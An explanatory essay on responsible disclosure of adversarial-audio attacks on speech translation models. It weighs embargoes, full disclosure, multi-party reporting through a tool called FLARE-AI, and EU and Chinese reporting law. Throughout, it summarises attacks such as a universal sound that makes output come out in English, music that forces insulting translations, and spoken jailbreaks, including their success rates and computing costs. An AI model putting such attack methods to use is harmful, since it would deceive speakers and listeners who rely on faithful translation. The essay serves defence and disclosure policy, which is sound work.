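|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | ExampleSpeech 2B, version 1.1, downloaded 5 October 2026 from the developer's own page; SHA-256 fingerprint of the weights file attached |
| Decoding settings | Beam search with five candidates, no random sampling, 32-bit arithmetic, default length limit |
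| Language pair | English speech to German text |
| Audio format | 16,000 samples per second, one channel, uncompressed |
| Perturbation | One fixed sound, 1.0 second long, added after the speech; largest sample 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1; file attached |
| Attacker's aim | The model writes English instead of German. A trial succeeds only if the whole output is English |
| Success rate with files | 412 of 500 recordings, or 82% (95% interval 79% to 85%); no recording played a part in computing the sound |
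| Comparison | Random noise of the same length and loudness: 6 of 500, or 1% |
| Playback conditions | Phone one metre from the microphone, sound at 70 decibels and speech at 60, furnished office: 18 of 60 trials, or 30% (95% interval 20% to 43%) |
| Defences tried | Saving the audio as MP3 lowered success to 291 of 500, or 58%. A check on the output language flagged all 412 successful attacks |
| Products likely to be affected | The developer's hosted service, which the finder did not test; two captioning apps whose credits name the model |
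| Known misuse | None |
| Others informed | Nobody |
| Planned publication | Report sent 10 November 2026. Details public on 8 February 2027, or 30 days after a new checkpoint or instructions for deployers, if either appears by then. No later than 10 March 2027 |
| Attachments and contact | Test script, list of recordings, result of every trial; name, email address and encryption key |

Several entries in a vulnerability report keep the developer from wrongly concluding that the attack doesn't work. The report identifies the weights file because converting the weights may change how they are rounded. Changing the sample rate or compressing the audio can alter a carefully computed sound. Without the decoding settings, the developer might test with a different number of candidate translations and get a different result.

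The report also gives separate figures for files and playback. A company that translates uploaded videos would care most about the 82% for files, while one that sells conference interpreting software would care more about the 30% for playback. The finder has not tested the hosted service, so "likely to be affected" is a guess that the developer can check more safely.

### Why the report needs a success rate

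For many software bugs, a single input that crashes the program is enough to prove the fault and test the repair. A single recording can also prove a fault in a speech model, because a model with fixed weights and no random sampling should give the same wrong translation nearly every time. But the claim that a perturbation is universal covers speech the finder has never heard, and one successful recording doesn't show whether the sound works on 80% of sentences or 1%.

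Playing the sound through a loudspeaker adds more variation, because the speaker's voice, the echoes and the timing change with every attempt. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Wu and colleagues reported a 10% success rate in the quieter of their two successful room tests. At that rate, a developer who tried such a sound ten times would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no successes, and might close the report as a false alarm. The developer would need 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

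The number of trials matters just as much. Two successes in five attempts and 40 in 100 both give a rate of 40%, but the 95% interval is about 5% to 85% for five attempts and about 30% to 50% for a hundred. Two successes in five show that the attack can succeed, but give very little idea how often.

The developer can also use a success rate to judge a fix. A new checkpoint might translate the one example correctly even though the old sound still works on half of all other recordings. Retesting the same 500 recordings would show whether the rate had fallen from 82% to 60% or to 2%. The finder and the developer could then discuss whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more useful than arguing about whether the bug is "fixed".

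### If the developer cannot patch the model

The main objection to reporting first is that an embargo makes sense only if it ends with a patch. *Securing AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix only part of the problem, and are either expensive or considerably reduce performance. Even a good patch would not reach copies that people have already downloaded. On this view, if the model is as easy to attack on day 90 as it was on day 1, the embargo has kept deployers ignorant for three months without protecting anyone.

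CSET also finds that attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and fail often, and that they have done less damage in the real world than in the laboratory. If that holds for speech translation, an embargo would prevent less harm. The room tests on Seamless partly support this, although music that produces a chosen insult in more than half of trials is still a threat.

Defenders of private reporting can answer that a developer can help without changing the weights. NVIDIA could start screening audio in its hosted Canary service before the method is public. Either company could prepare instructions for people who run copies on which uses to avoid or which outputs to check. CERT/CC gives similar advice for ordinary software. When no timely fix is possible, it says, a vendor or third party can tell deployers how to limit the damage, sometimes just by disabling a feature. CERT/CC still prefers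 a full fix in nearly all cases, and an attacker who knows about a filter may find a way around it.

Training a new speech model could easily take longer than Project Zero's 90-day embargo, but writing a warning and adding a basic filter should take weeks. If the developer has no plan to retrain, CERT/CC's 45 days looks like the better starting point. A developer that does plan to retrain could ask for longer if it can show progress, since CERT/CC accepts the same reason for hard changes.

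The warning itself also can't stay private indefinitely. Meta may be able to write directly to the people who requested SeamlessExpressive. But people can get SeamlessM4T and Canary without asking the developer, so the most practical place for a warning is the public download page, which attackers can also read. Once the instructions are ready, the developer must either publish them or leave most deployers uninformed, and there is little reason to continue the embargo after that.

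## The case for publishing at once

If a warning has to become public eventually, some people would publish the paper, code and audio as soon as the results hold up, and let Meta or NVIDIA read them along with everyone else. They argue that an embargo barely slows attackers, because researchers have known for years that altered audio can fool speech models, so one more attack reveals little, and anyone with the weights could have computed it already. They also argue that an embargo delays defenders, because companies running copies that the developer doesn't know about can learn of the danger only from a public source, and people who build defences need a working attack to test them against.

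### The full-disclosure tradition

This argument predates machine learning security. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing vulnerabilities "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to keep the details to themselves. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) accused Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict such information.

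Six years later Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, gave an economic reason for publishing. A vulnerability hurts users much more than the company that sold the software, so the company treats it as a public relations problem, and publication makes that problem harder to ignore. By his account, companies ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. When researchers announced a vulnerability but held back the details, companies called it "theoretical". They started fixing vulnerabilities only when researchers published the full details.

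Secrecy also has to work, which Schneier (2008) doubts in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*. Attackers would have to do no research of their own, nobody else could find the same vulnerability, and the results could never leak. He praises a Dutch court for blaming the chip maker NXP's losses on the faulty chip it sold rather than on the article that exposed the flaw.

The economic point applies fairly well to speech translation. If a tune makes Canary produce an insulting translation, the speaker and the listener bear the consequences, not NVIDIA. But bad publicity puts the most pressure on a company that could lose customers, and Meta gives SeamlessM4T away for noncommercial use. Meta might find it easier to stop releasing such models than to make them more robust.

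Marcus Ranum, another security expert, opposed the tradition. He thought disclosure was a marketing ploy that had only created a "grey-market economy in exploits", according to *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, a post by smcalearney (2007) on the Bugtraq mailing list. Even Schneier concedes that full disclosure informs attackers at the same time as everyone else. He calls a private head start for the vendor "a good idea", as long as it is backed by the threat of publication. His argument is therefore a good reason to refuse open-ended secrecy, but a much weaker reason to refuse to wait 45 days.

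### A known weakness and a new method

In 2018 Carlini and Wagner published a white-box attack that made a neural speech recogniser transcribe a recording as a phrase the attacker chose. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) described a universal perturbation, a precomputed sound that an attacker could add to any recording. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) presented attacks that used one sound to force the same false transcript from many recordings, and included tests with the sound played before the speech as well as on top of it.

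When Meta released SeamlessM4T v2 in November 2023, the main ideas behind the later attacks were already public, at least for speech recognition. Anyone building a product on the model had good reason to assume it shared the weakness.

But someone can know that a weakness exists without having an attack that works. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* claims that existing attacks on speech recognisers are ineffective against models that write one token at a time. That seems too strong, since its own core method raises the probability of a chosen sentence in much the same way as ordinary training does. The experience of Wu and colleagues is more convincing. Their readers learn from it to put a fixed sound after the speech and to compute that sound on varied recordings, and can skip the attempts that failed.

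The premise that everyone already knows the attack is strongest for attacks on a single recording, because an attacker could probably have achieved most of the result by applying a familiar method to a sensible target. It is weaker for a universal perturbation, where an attacker learns from the paper which of several plausible ideas succeeds.

The argument that deployers should have expected such attacks since 2018 also weakens the case for publishing at once. If the weakness is already familiar, deployers lose little by hearing about the latest attack six weeks later.

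### From a paper to a sound file

The claim that anyone with the weights can compute the attack also needs some qualification. Wu and colleagues specify a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory in the instructions published with their code. They estimate that reproducing the universal attack takes 25 minutes of a person's time and 36 hours of computing. One command trains the sound and another tests it. If such a card rented for 50 cents an hour, the computing would cost $18.

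That is cheap, but the estimate covers only running finished code. Someone with only the paper would first have to write the program, which might take a competent engineer days or weeks. Someone with only the weights would also need the idea for the attack. But a person who downloads a finished universal perturbation needs only a phone to play it. Liu and colleagues similarly write that their adversarial music "significantly reduces the cost of launching the attack" because an attacker can reuse one piece many times.

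A finished file also removes a chance to catch the attacker. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker working on someone else's system must first probe it with many similar inputs, which the operator can notice. In their tests on a small image classifier, a simple detector caught an attacker in 59 of 100 attempts on an ordinary model and in 93 of 100 on a model trained to resist attacks. An attacker could avoid detection by mixing in enough harmless requests, but that takes more requests and some guesswork. They accept that once an attacker has a prepared input, only a robust model will help.

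When a model's weights are public, skilled attackers can already do all their probing on a private copy. Publishing the adversarial sound gives the same advantage to people who could not have computed it themselves.

The file won't work everywhere, because the finder computed it for one set of weights. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, note that attacks may not transfer well between locally fine-tuned versions of a model. A company that has retrained Canary on its own telephone calls might be safe from a file computed for the original checkpoint, but people who run that checkpoint would not be.

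### Who needs the details

Publication is often the only way to reach deployers whom the developer doesn't know. Musser and colleagues observe that companies may leave AI systems online with known vulnerabilities when a complete fix is impossible, so deployers have a practical reason to want the information. A conference organiser who knows about the one-second sound could set the interpreting software to ignore anything after the speaker stops, or keep a human interpreter on call.

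However, the right people may not read a published paper. A charity that uses SeamlessM4T to translate interviews probably doesn't follow the USENIX Security Symposium. It also doesn't need the loss function or the sound file. A short advisory would serve it better, and a finder could publish that alone.

Researchers who build defences need technical details. MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* describes how two doctoral students at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi recently altered spoken requests so that open speech models would give harmful answers. Their attack succeeded 76% to 82% of the time on one model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. They then used it to develop a defence that changes the model's internal signals while it runs, with no retraining. The same kind of research can protect people directly. Liu and colleagues mention AntiFake, which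 adds adversarial sound to a person's recordings so that others can't clone the voice.

Still, the students used simple gradient methods on models they could download. Researchers can often begin work on a defence with only the method and the weights, and a finished adversarial sound mainly helps them compare defences.

Publishing code is useful because it lets other people find mistakes. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences whose published evaluation contained flaws. Other researchers spotted some of them because the code was public. Similarly, a reader with the untranslation code could test the background music on its own, which the untranslation paper does not do. Apruzzese and colleagues want a "just culture" in which authors release code without fear of blame for honest errors.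 However, this is an argument for openness rather than speed, since a finder could release the code after an embargo.

Openness has also not produced the defences its supporters hope for. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that after a decade of published attacks and defences, the field is hardly closer to securing AI applications. They put much of the blame on reviewers, who they say hold defences to a far stricter standard than attacks. Delaying publication would not change how reviewers judge defences, but their account makes it hard to believe that defenders will turn a new attack into protection within weeks.

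### What real attackers use

This may not matter much, because criminals have easier options. Apruzzese and colleagues investigated this by examining a commercial system that uses machine learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had collected 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the system. The most common tricks, none of which seemed to require gradients, were changing the style of the company's name, blurring its logo and cropping the image.

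A search of a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The phishing study may understate how common gradient attacks are, because the researchers examined only pages that the system found uncertain. A successful adversarial example could make the system confident that a phishing page is harmless, and the researchers would never have seen that page. They acknowledge that nobody can be sure how an attacker made a page without asking the attacker.

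Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Security researchers carried out three of them. In the fourth, two fraudsters in China fooled a facial recognition system in 2018 to issue fake tax invoices, using high-definition photographs, a deepfake app and a modified phone that bypassed its own camera. Musser and colleagues also describe most attacks as confined to research settings, but report some evidence of real ones. Their workshop participants expected more wherever an attacker could gain money or a strategic advantage.

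This evidence is only partly relevant to Seamless and Canary. The phishers faced a closed system and could not have computed its gradients directly, whereas Meta and NVIDIA publish their models' weights. All three studies also appeared before either paper on Seamless, so they can't show whether anyone has misused those attacks since. Misuse would also be hard to spot, because even a listener who suspected the software would probably call it a bad translation rather than report an attack.

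The studies suggest that attackers choose whatever works with little effort. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in an exchange reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that the engineering around an adversarial example takes more resources than computing it. If he is right, publishing a description of the untranslation attack adds little risk, because few criminals would bother to rebuild it. With a ready-made sound, the engineering is already done, which is a reason to hold back the file even if the paper is published at once.

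### Releasing some of it now

A finder can publish the paper at once but withhold whatever would be most useful to an attacker. The table below compares the main options for a universal perturbation.

| Released on the first day | What other researchers can check | What an attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, code and sound | All the results, immediately | A way to play the sound |
| Paper and code; sound later | The method, after computing a new sound | A suitable graphics card and about a day and a half |
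| Paper; code and sound later | The reasoning, or the results after rewriting the program | The skill and time to write the program, plus the graphics card |
| Paper; code on request | The same, with faster checks for people the finder approves | The same, or a convincing false identity |
| Everything, with notice to the developer that day | All the results, immediately | A way to play the sound |

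Withholding only the adversarial sound would stop a prankster with no technical skill, but anyone with the training code and a suitable graphics card can make another one over a weekend. A finder who wants to slow those people down also has to delay the script that computes the universal perturbation. The finder could still release the code for attacking single recordings with the paper, so that readers could test at least part of the work.

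Some samples are riskier to publish than others. An altered recording of one sentence mostly lets listeners hear how loud the added sound is, and an attacker can do little with it except replay it. A finder could post these recordings on a demo page immediately and wait to release the universal perturbation and any adversarial music, which an attacker could reuse.

During any delay, readers have to trust the finder. At the Black Hat conference in 2006, two researchers claimed that they could take over an Apple laptop in less than a minute, but showed a video instead of doing it live. *Faux Disclosure* (Schneier, 2006) recommended an essay that used the term "faux disclosure" for this practice of announcing a vulnerability without really disclosing it. A developer can easily dismiss such a claim, just as software companies once dismissed vulnerabilities as theoretical. To limit the problem,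 the finder could send the audio file privately to the developer and a few independent researchers, and publish its SHA-256 fingerprint. When the file is released, anyone can confirm that it is the one the paper describes.

The finder should also announce a release date in the paper. The date can't depend on every copy of the model being safe, so a fixed period such as CERT/CC's 45 days is more practical.

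Releasing code on request has no natural end date, and the finder has to decide who counts as a genuine researcher. A doctoral student at an unknown university may get no answer, while anyone who does receive the code can pass it on. The paper itself may also reveal much of what the finder is trying to protect. When authors can't release everything, Apruzzese and colleagues recommend describing the models and attacks in enough detail for others to recreate them, but an attacker could follow the same description.

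Telling the developer on the day of publication withholds nothing from other researchers or from attackers. It ensures that the right team has the files and someone to contact, which is better than leaving NVIDIA to discover a musical attack on Canary by chance. But there is seldom a good reason to wait that long. Finders usually have a working attack well before they have a finished paper. If they write to the developer when the experiments succeed and then take seven weeks to write up the results, the developer gets more than 45 days' notice without delaying the paper.

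## The case for telling everyone affected

Giving NVIDIA seven weeks' notice of an attack doesn't help Meta if the same attack works on Seamless, or a captioning company that runs its own copy of Canary. Some people therefore consider a private report to one developer too narrow. They want the finder, or a coordinator acting for the finder, to warn every organisation that could reduce the harm before the attack becomes public.

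An attack on one developer's model can also work on others, because many companies build on the same weights or because separately trained models share a weakness. Lauren McIlvenny directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says that people who spot a problem in one model don't check all the other vendors' models for it. The vendor that receives the report may not check either, since it gains little by testing its competitors' models.

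The musical attack by Liu and colleagues worked on both Seamless and Canary, but a tune computed for one might not work on the other. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack on one AI system will likely succeed on another. A finder should test whether adversarial audio transfers rather than assume it does, and testing takes little effort when both models are free to download. If only the method transfers, both developers still need the report, but companies that run Canary are at less risk from a file made for Seamless.

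### From vulnerabilities to flaws

The argument for wider reporting started with what people should be able to report. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a process for reporting "flaws", defined as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Intent is the model's purpose, and scope is the set of inputs and uses the developer vouches for, except for any known weaknesses the developer excludes. The developer would state both in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users.

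A finder would submit sample inputs together with outputs that the model should not have produced. The vendor would check that the samples support the report, then decide whether the behaviour violates the model card. It could reject the report if the samples were unrepresentative, since every model makes some mistakes. The finder could appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data.

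The result would depend heavily on what Meta promised in the model card. If Meta promised output in the chosen language whatever the background sound, the untranslation attack would reveal a flaw. Meta could also exclude adversarial audio. Cattell and colleagues give an example of such an exclusion for an image model. It lists adversarial examples as a known vulnerability and rules out using the model for sensitive applications. A vendor could use an exclusion like that to avoid responsibility, but it would also warn everyone who reads the card before downloading the model, including people no finder could contact.

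Under a "common use" clause, once enough people used a general-purpose model for some task, the vendor could no longer exclude that task from the model's card. Cattell and colleagues don't specify how many people would be enough, and usage would be hard to measure for models with downloadable weights.

Their process still sends each report to one vendor. Yet they explain that the same weakness can be reportable in one system and not in another, because a company that builds a product on a model may add protections or promises that the model's developer did not. NVIDIA could reasonably exclude adversarial music from Canary's model card, while a company that sold Canary-based interpreting to hospitals could not. A report sent only to NVIDIA would then not reach the company with the stronger obligation.

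*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, addresses the wider question of how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. It followed a 2024 workshop whose participants, according to Carnegie Mellon University, called for standard reports, disclosure programmes and better ways to share information about flaws. The definition of a flaw also changed and now covers conditions that let someone violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Under that definition, a user who asks for a German translation and hears an insult that nobody spoke has a reasonable complaint, even if the model card contained no guarantees.

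*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a coordination centre that would label each report and let organisations subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta, for example, might subscribe to "Llama 3.3". A small company that subscribed to a label for Canary 1B v2 could receive warnings even if neither NVIDIA nor the finder knew the company existed. An attacker could try to subscribe too, so the centre would have to vet subscribers or send only what it was willing to make public.

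### Twelve reporting systems compared

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how 12 of the most prominent reporting systems work in practice. Four belong to AI companies (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google), and CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE run another three. The other five are Mozilla's bug bounty programme 0DIN, an OECD framework, and three public databases of AI failures (AVID, AIID and AIAAIC). The survey doesn't cover Meta's or NVIDIA's channel, so a finder can't use it to learn how either company would handle a report about Seamless or Canary.

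| Feature | Result across the 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Accept anonymous reports | 3 |
| Offer a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Coordinate with other organisations | 8 |
| Accept reports only about the operator's own products | 4 |
| Total fields on the form | From 7 (OpenAI's Bugcrowd form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS) |

Longpre and colleagues' count of eight makes sharing look more common than it is, because it includes any system whose operators had a process for sharing reports, whether or not they used it. They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the problem or plans to, although recipients said they need this information to set priorities. The OECD's entry is a framework that doesn't yet accept submissions from the public, which leaves at most 11 forms that a finder could fill in.

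Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including one each from Meta and NVIDIA. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted more detail. Developers, for example, wanted to know the exact version of the model and whether the finder had used it through a website, an API or another company's product. A finder who tests downloaded weights would need to say so.

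Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Ghosh, who works at Hugging Face, helped write both the 2024 proposal and the survey, and the survey team was designing its own system. Readers can easily check the survey's counts against the forms, but the forms don't record how many finders gave up or how many companies never received a warning they needed.

### How FLARE-AI routes a report

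FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a website where a finder goes through eight steps to write one report for several organisations.

The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site refuses the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the finder is reporting a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and the site then hides questions that don't apply.

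The second step covers the finder's contact details and the affected system. Later steps cover the likely harm, a description of the flaw, evidence, instructions for reproducing it and any plans to publish. Only six of the 30 fields are required.

In the eighth step, the site turns the answers into a file that software can read and suggests recipients. These include the developer of any model the finder has named, CERT/CC for a security vulnerability, and incident databases for harm that has already happened. The finder can change the selection, then send the report through the site or download it to send privately. According to Longpre and colleagues, the site doesn't store reports centrally.

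FLARE-AI's developers worked with CERT/CC, MITRE, AIID, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and say that several of these have committed to receiving reports through it. CERT/CC is the clearest case, since Carnegie Mellon University describes a connection between FLARE-AI and VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerability reports. A finder shouldn't assume that every company on the list has agreed to receive reports, because some may only have helped with the design.

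The site went live on 1 July 2026 as a demo. In their announcement, Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and they were still building the other connections. They invited readers to submit a first test report. Security researchers had already tried early versions by reporting real flaws, which led to improvements such as an "unknown" option. Neither the paper nor the announcement measures whether a report reaches more organisations this way or leads to a faster fix.

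### Sending an attack on Seamless and Canary

Suppose a finder discovers a new way to compute music that makes both SeamlessM4T v2 and Canary 1B v2 produce an insult. As far as the finder knows, nobody has misused the method yet, but someone could. The answers to the first three questions are therefore no, yes and no, which should make this a vulnerability report.

The finder names both models and the exact weights files. The finder could list the likely harm as harassment, which FLARE-AI classes as a psychological harm, and add damage to the speaker's reputation. The form has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society, so an insult at a business meeting could be rated serious for the two people involved and trivial for everyone else.

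The finder then uploads at least one tune for each model and describes each file separately. A small table showing how the Seamless and Canary tunes each perform on both models would help. If each tune worked only on the model it was made for, Meta and NVIDIA would know that blocking the attached file won't stop the next one.

At the last step, the site should suggest Meta, NVIDIA and CERT/CC. But the announcement doesn't say whether Meta or NVIDIA has agreed to receive reports through the site, and neither is among the named developers that helped design it. For now, the safest course is to download the report, send it to each company's own security channel, and use FLARE-AI or VINCE to reach CERT/CC. The finder writes the report only once but has to submit it two or three times.

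The finder doesn't have to send everyone the same thing. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Recipient | What it could do before publication | What the finder sends |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and NVIDIA | Reproduce the attack, test defences and write instructions for users | The full report, code and tunes, at the start |
| CERT/CC | Look for other affected vendors and agree one publication date | The full report, at the start |
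| Developers of similar models, such as Alibaba | Test their own models | A description of the method, after the finder or CERT/CC has reason to think that it applies |
| Hugging Face | Prepare a notice for the download pages | The model names, the date and the text of the warning |
| Known deployers | Add a filter or arrange for a human interpreter | Protective advice, a few days before publication |
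| Incident databases and unknown deployers | Nothing | The public advisory, on the day |

For the unknown deployers in the last row, telling everyone affected still means publishing, which is a serious limit on the whole position.

### Leaks and confusion

The most obvious objection, which Project Zero and CISA both raise, is that more recipients mean more leaks. If each recipient has an independent chance q of leaking a report during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is:

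1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the details, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk of a leak would be about 4% with two recipients, 22% with 12 and 64% with 50. Real recipients differ, and one careless company could add more risk than ten careful ones, but the risk still grows quickly as more recipients are told.

Supporters of wider reporting can reply that the harm from a leak is limited by how much the recipient knew. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that give developers the full technical details but give incident databases only public information. They admit that gathering flaw reports in one place would create a target for attackers, and say that not storing them centrally reduces the danger. This protects the reporting website but leaves reports exposed in the inboxes of the companies that receive them.

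Advice can also reveal the attack. If a finder had told conference organisers to ignore any sound after the speaker stops, a competent reader could have guessed much of the universal attack by Wu and colleagues. This is a good reason to warn deployers late in the embargo. A few days' notice may be enough to arrange a human interpreter, and it leaves less time for a rumour to spread.

The objection is much weaker when a method is already public. A finder who discovers that Liu and colleagues' published method also works on another open model reveals little by telling a dozen companies.

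Sending a report to several organizations also makes it less clear who should act. Meta could wait for NVIDIA, NVIDIA could wait for CERT/CC, and Hugging Face could reasonably say that it didn't train either model. The finder should therefore name a lead and ask each recipient for a specific action.

CERT/CC is the natural coordinator when two developers are involved. Its staff and a team that specialises in AI security incidents will review reports from FLARE-AI and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can therefore decline, which would leave the finder to coordinate. A doctoral student should be able to manage two developers and one deadline, but not twenty companies in several countries.

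Some reports will also waste the recipients' time. According to El Destape's July 2026 news report *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, specialists expect FLARE-AI to struggle with irrelevant reports and to need backing from bodies with enough authority to validate cases. Duplicate reports could be a particular problem with adversarial audio, because an attacker's program can generate any number of different tunes that exploit the same weakness. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted suggested matching reports by meaning rather than exact wording. For audio, the recipient would have to compare the affected model and the attack method, since the sound files could have almost nothing in common.

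A finder can deal with much of this by asking whether a particular recipient could do something useful with advance notice. Transluce, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, takes a similar approach in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, where it promises developers advance notice if this is reasonably likely to reduce harm. Applied to other recipients as well, the test justifies telling both Meta and NVIDIA about an attack on both their models, but not sending the tune to every company that might use a speech model.

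### European reporting duties

Some recipients are legally required to pass on what they know. Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not for submitting reports to regulators, so using it doesn't meet that requirement.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, places its reporting duties on manufacturers of digital products. Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. It must also inform affected users.

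A laboratory attack doesn't trigger the reporting duty in Article 14, which applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. Finders have no duty to report, but Article 15 lets them notify the authorities. From 11 December 2027, Article 13 will require a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component to tell whoever makes or maintains it. A company that found a vulnerability in the copy of Canary inside its captioning app would then have to tell NVIDIA, but not other companies that use Canary.

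The Act covers a paid captioning app on the EU market, but it is unsettled whether it covers downloadable weights. It defines software as computer code, and lawyers could dispute whether a file of trained numbers counts. It also covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and its recitals exclude free and open-source software that the manufacturer doesn't monetise.

SeamlessM4T probably doesn't meet the Act's definition of open-source software, because its licence bans commercial use and the definition requires that the software can be freely used, modified and redistributed. Meta could still argue that giving the model away for noncommercial use isn't a commercial activity. Canary's licence is more permissive, but NVIDIA also offers Canary models as a hosted service, which might count as monetising them. Hugging Face's position is clearer because, under the recitals,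 merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't place it on the market.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but not weaknesses, to the authorities in the country where the incident occurred, normally within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A false translation that led a hospital to give the wrong treatment could qualify, though an insulting translation at a conference rarely would.

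The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by what the complete system is for, so a speech model on a download page is not high-risk by itself. A provider that builds Canary into a tool for assessing asylum claims might have to report incidents even though NVIDIA would not. Even that is uncertain, because the Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, and one of its recitals gives the translation of initial documents as an example. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

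### China's limits on telling foreign parties

China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, issued by three government bodies in 2021, restrict finders directly. Article 9 applies to people who publish vulnerabilities, including at conferences. It bars them from giving unpublished information about a vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider.

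Until the information was public, a finder in China could therefore report an attack on Canary to NVIDIA, but not to CERT/CC, Hugging Face or a German company that uses Canary. Sending the report to all of them at once through FLARE-AI could break the rule. The rule is almost the reverse of telling everyone affected, because it allows a private report to the developer but blocks most other foreign recipients.

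Article 9 also bars finders from publishing before the provider has offered a remedy, unless they assess the need for earlier publication together with the provider and report to the authorities. They must publish protective measures along with the vulnerability, and may not release programs designed to exploit it. If a speech model has no effective fix, a finder could wait a long time for permission to publish the attack, and might never be able to release its code.

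Article 7 also requires a provider to report a vulnerability in its product within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A finder anywhere in the world who tells Alibaba about an attack on Qwen3-Omni should therefore expect that the ministry may learn of it within days. It can still be right to warn Alibaba, but the finder should consider this before including details of an unfixed attack on Seamless or Canary in the same message.

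It is unsettled whether these rules cover downloadable speech models. They apply to network products, including hardware and software, but don't mention trained weights or adversarial inputs. A translation app that a company supplies in China fits the definition of a network product much more easily than a file on Hugging Face. A finder in China who is unsure could write to the developer first, which Article 9 expressly permits, and get legal advice before contacting anyone else abroad.

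## Whether an adversarial example counts as a vulnerability

A company that receives a report of an adversarial recording can close the report by calling the wrong translation a quality problem. Its security team then has no reason to agree to an embargo, write an advisory or pay the finder, so the finder needs to argue that the attack is a security matter.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Few people write a security policy for a speech translation model, so the finder has to argue from an implicit one. Two rules seem hard to dispute. The user chooses the output language, and the speaker's words determine the meaning. The untranslation attack breaks the first rule, and the musical attack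 on Canary breaks the second. Ordinary mistranslations also break these rules by accident, but an attacker with the right sound can often break them at will.

### CERT/CC's note on gradient descent

CERT/CC took a very broad view in its March 2020 note on gradient descent (VU#425163), calling the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm". According to the note, an attacker can make a network trained by gradient descent output any label they choose, however small the permitted change to the input. CERT/CC gives three examples: a speech recogniser that an attacker can force to transcribe a clip as any chosen text, eyeglass frames that fool facial recognition, and road stickers that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course.

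A translation model's decoder picks each token from a fixed list, which amounts to classifying many times in a row. The note therefore fits Seamless and Canary fairly well, even though they aren't classifiers in the everyday sense. Its claim that an attacker can succeed within any distance ε is harder to accept. When Liu and colleagues cut their limit on the added sound to a tenth of its earlier value, they succeeded less than half as often against SeamlessM4T v2. A more patient attacker might have done better, but neither paper shows an attack that works no matter how small the change is.

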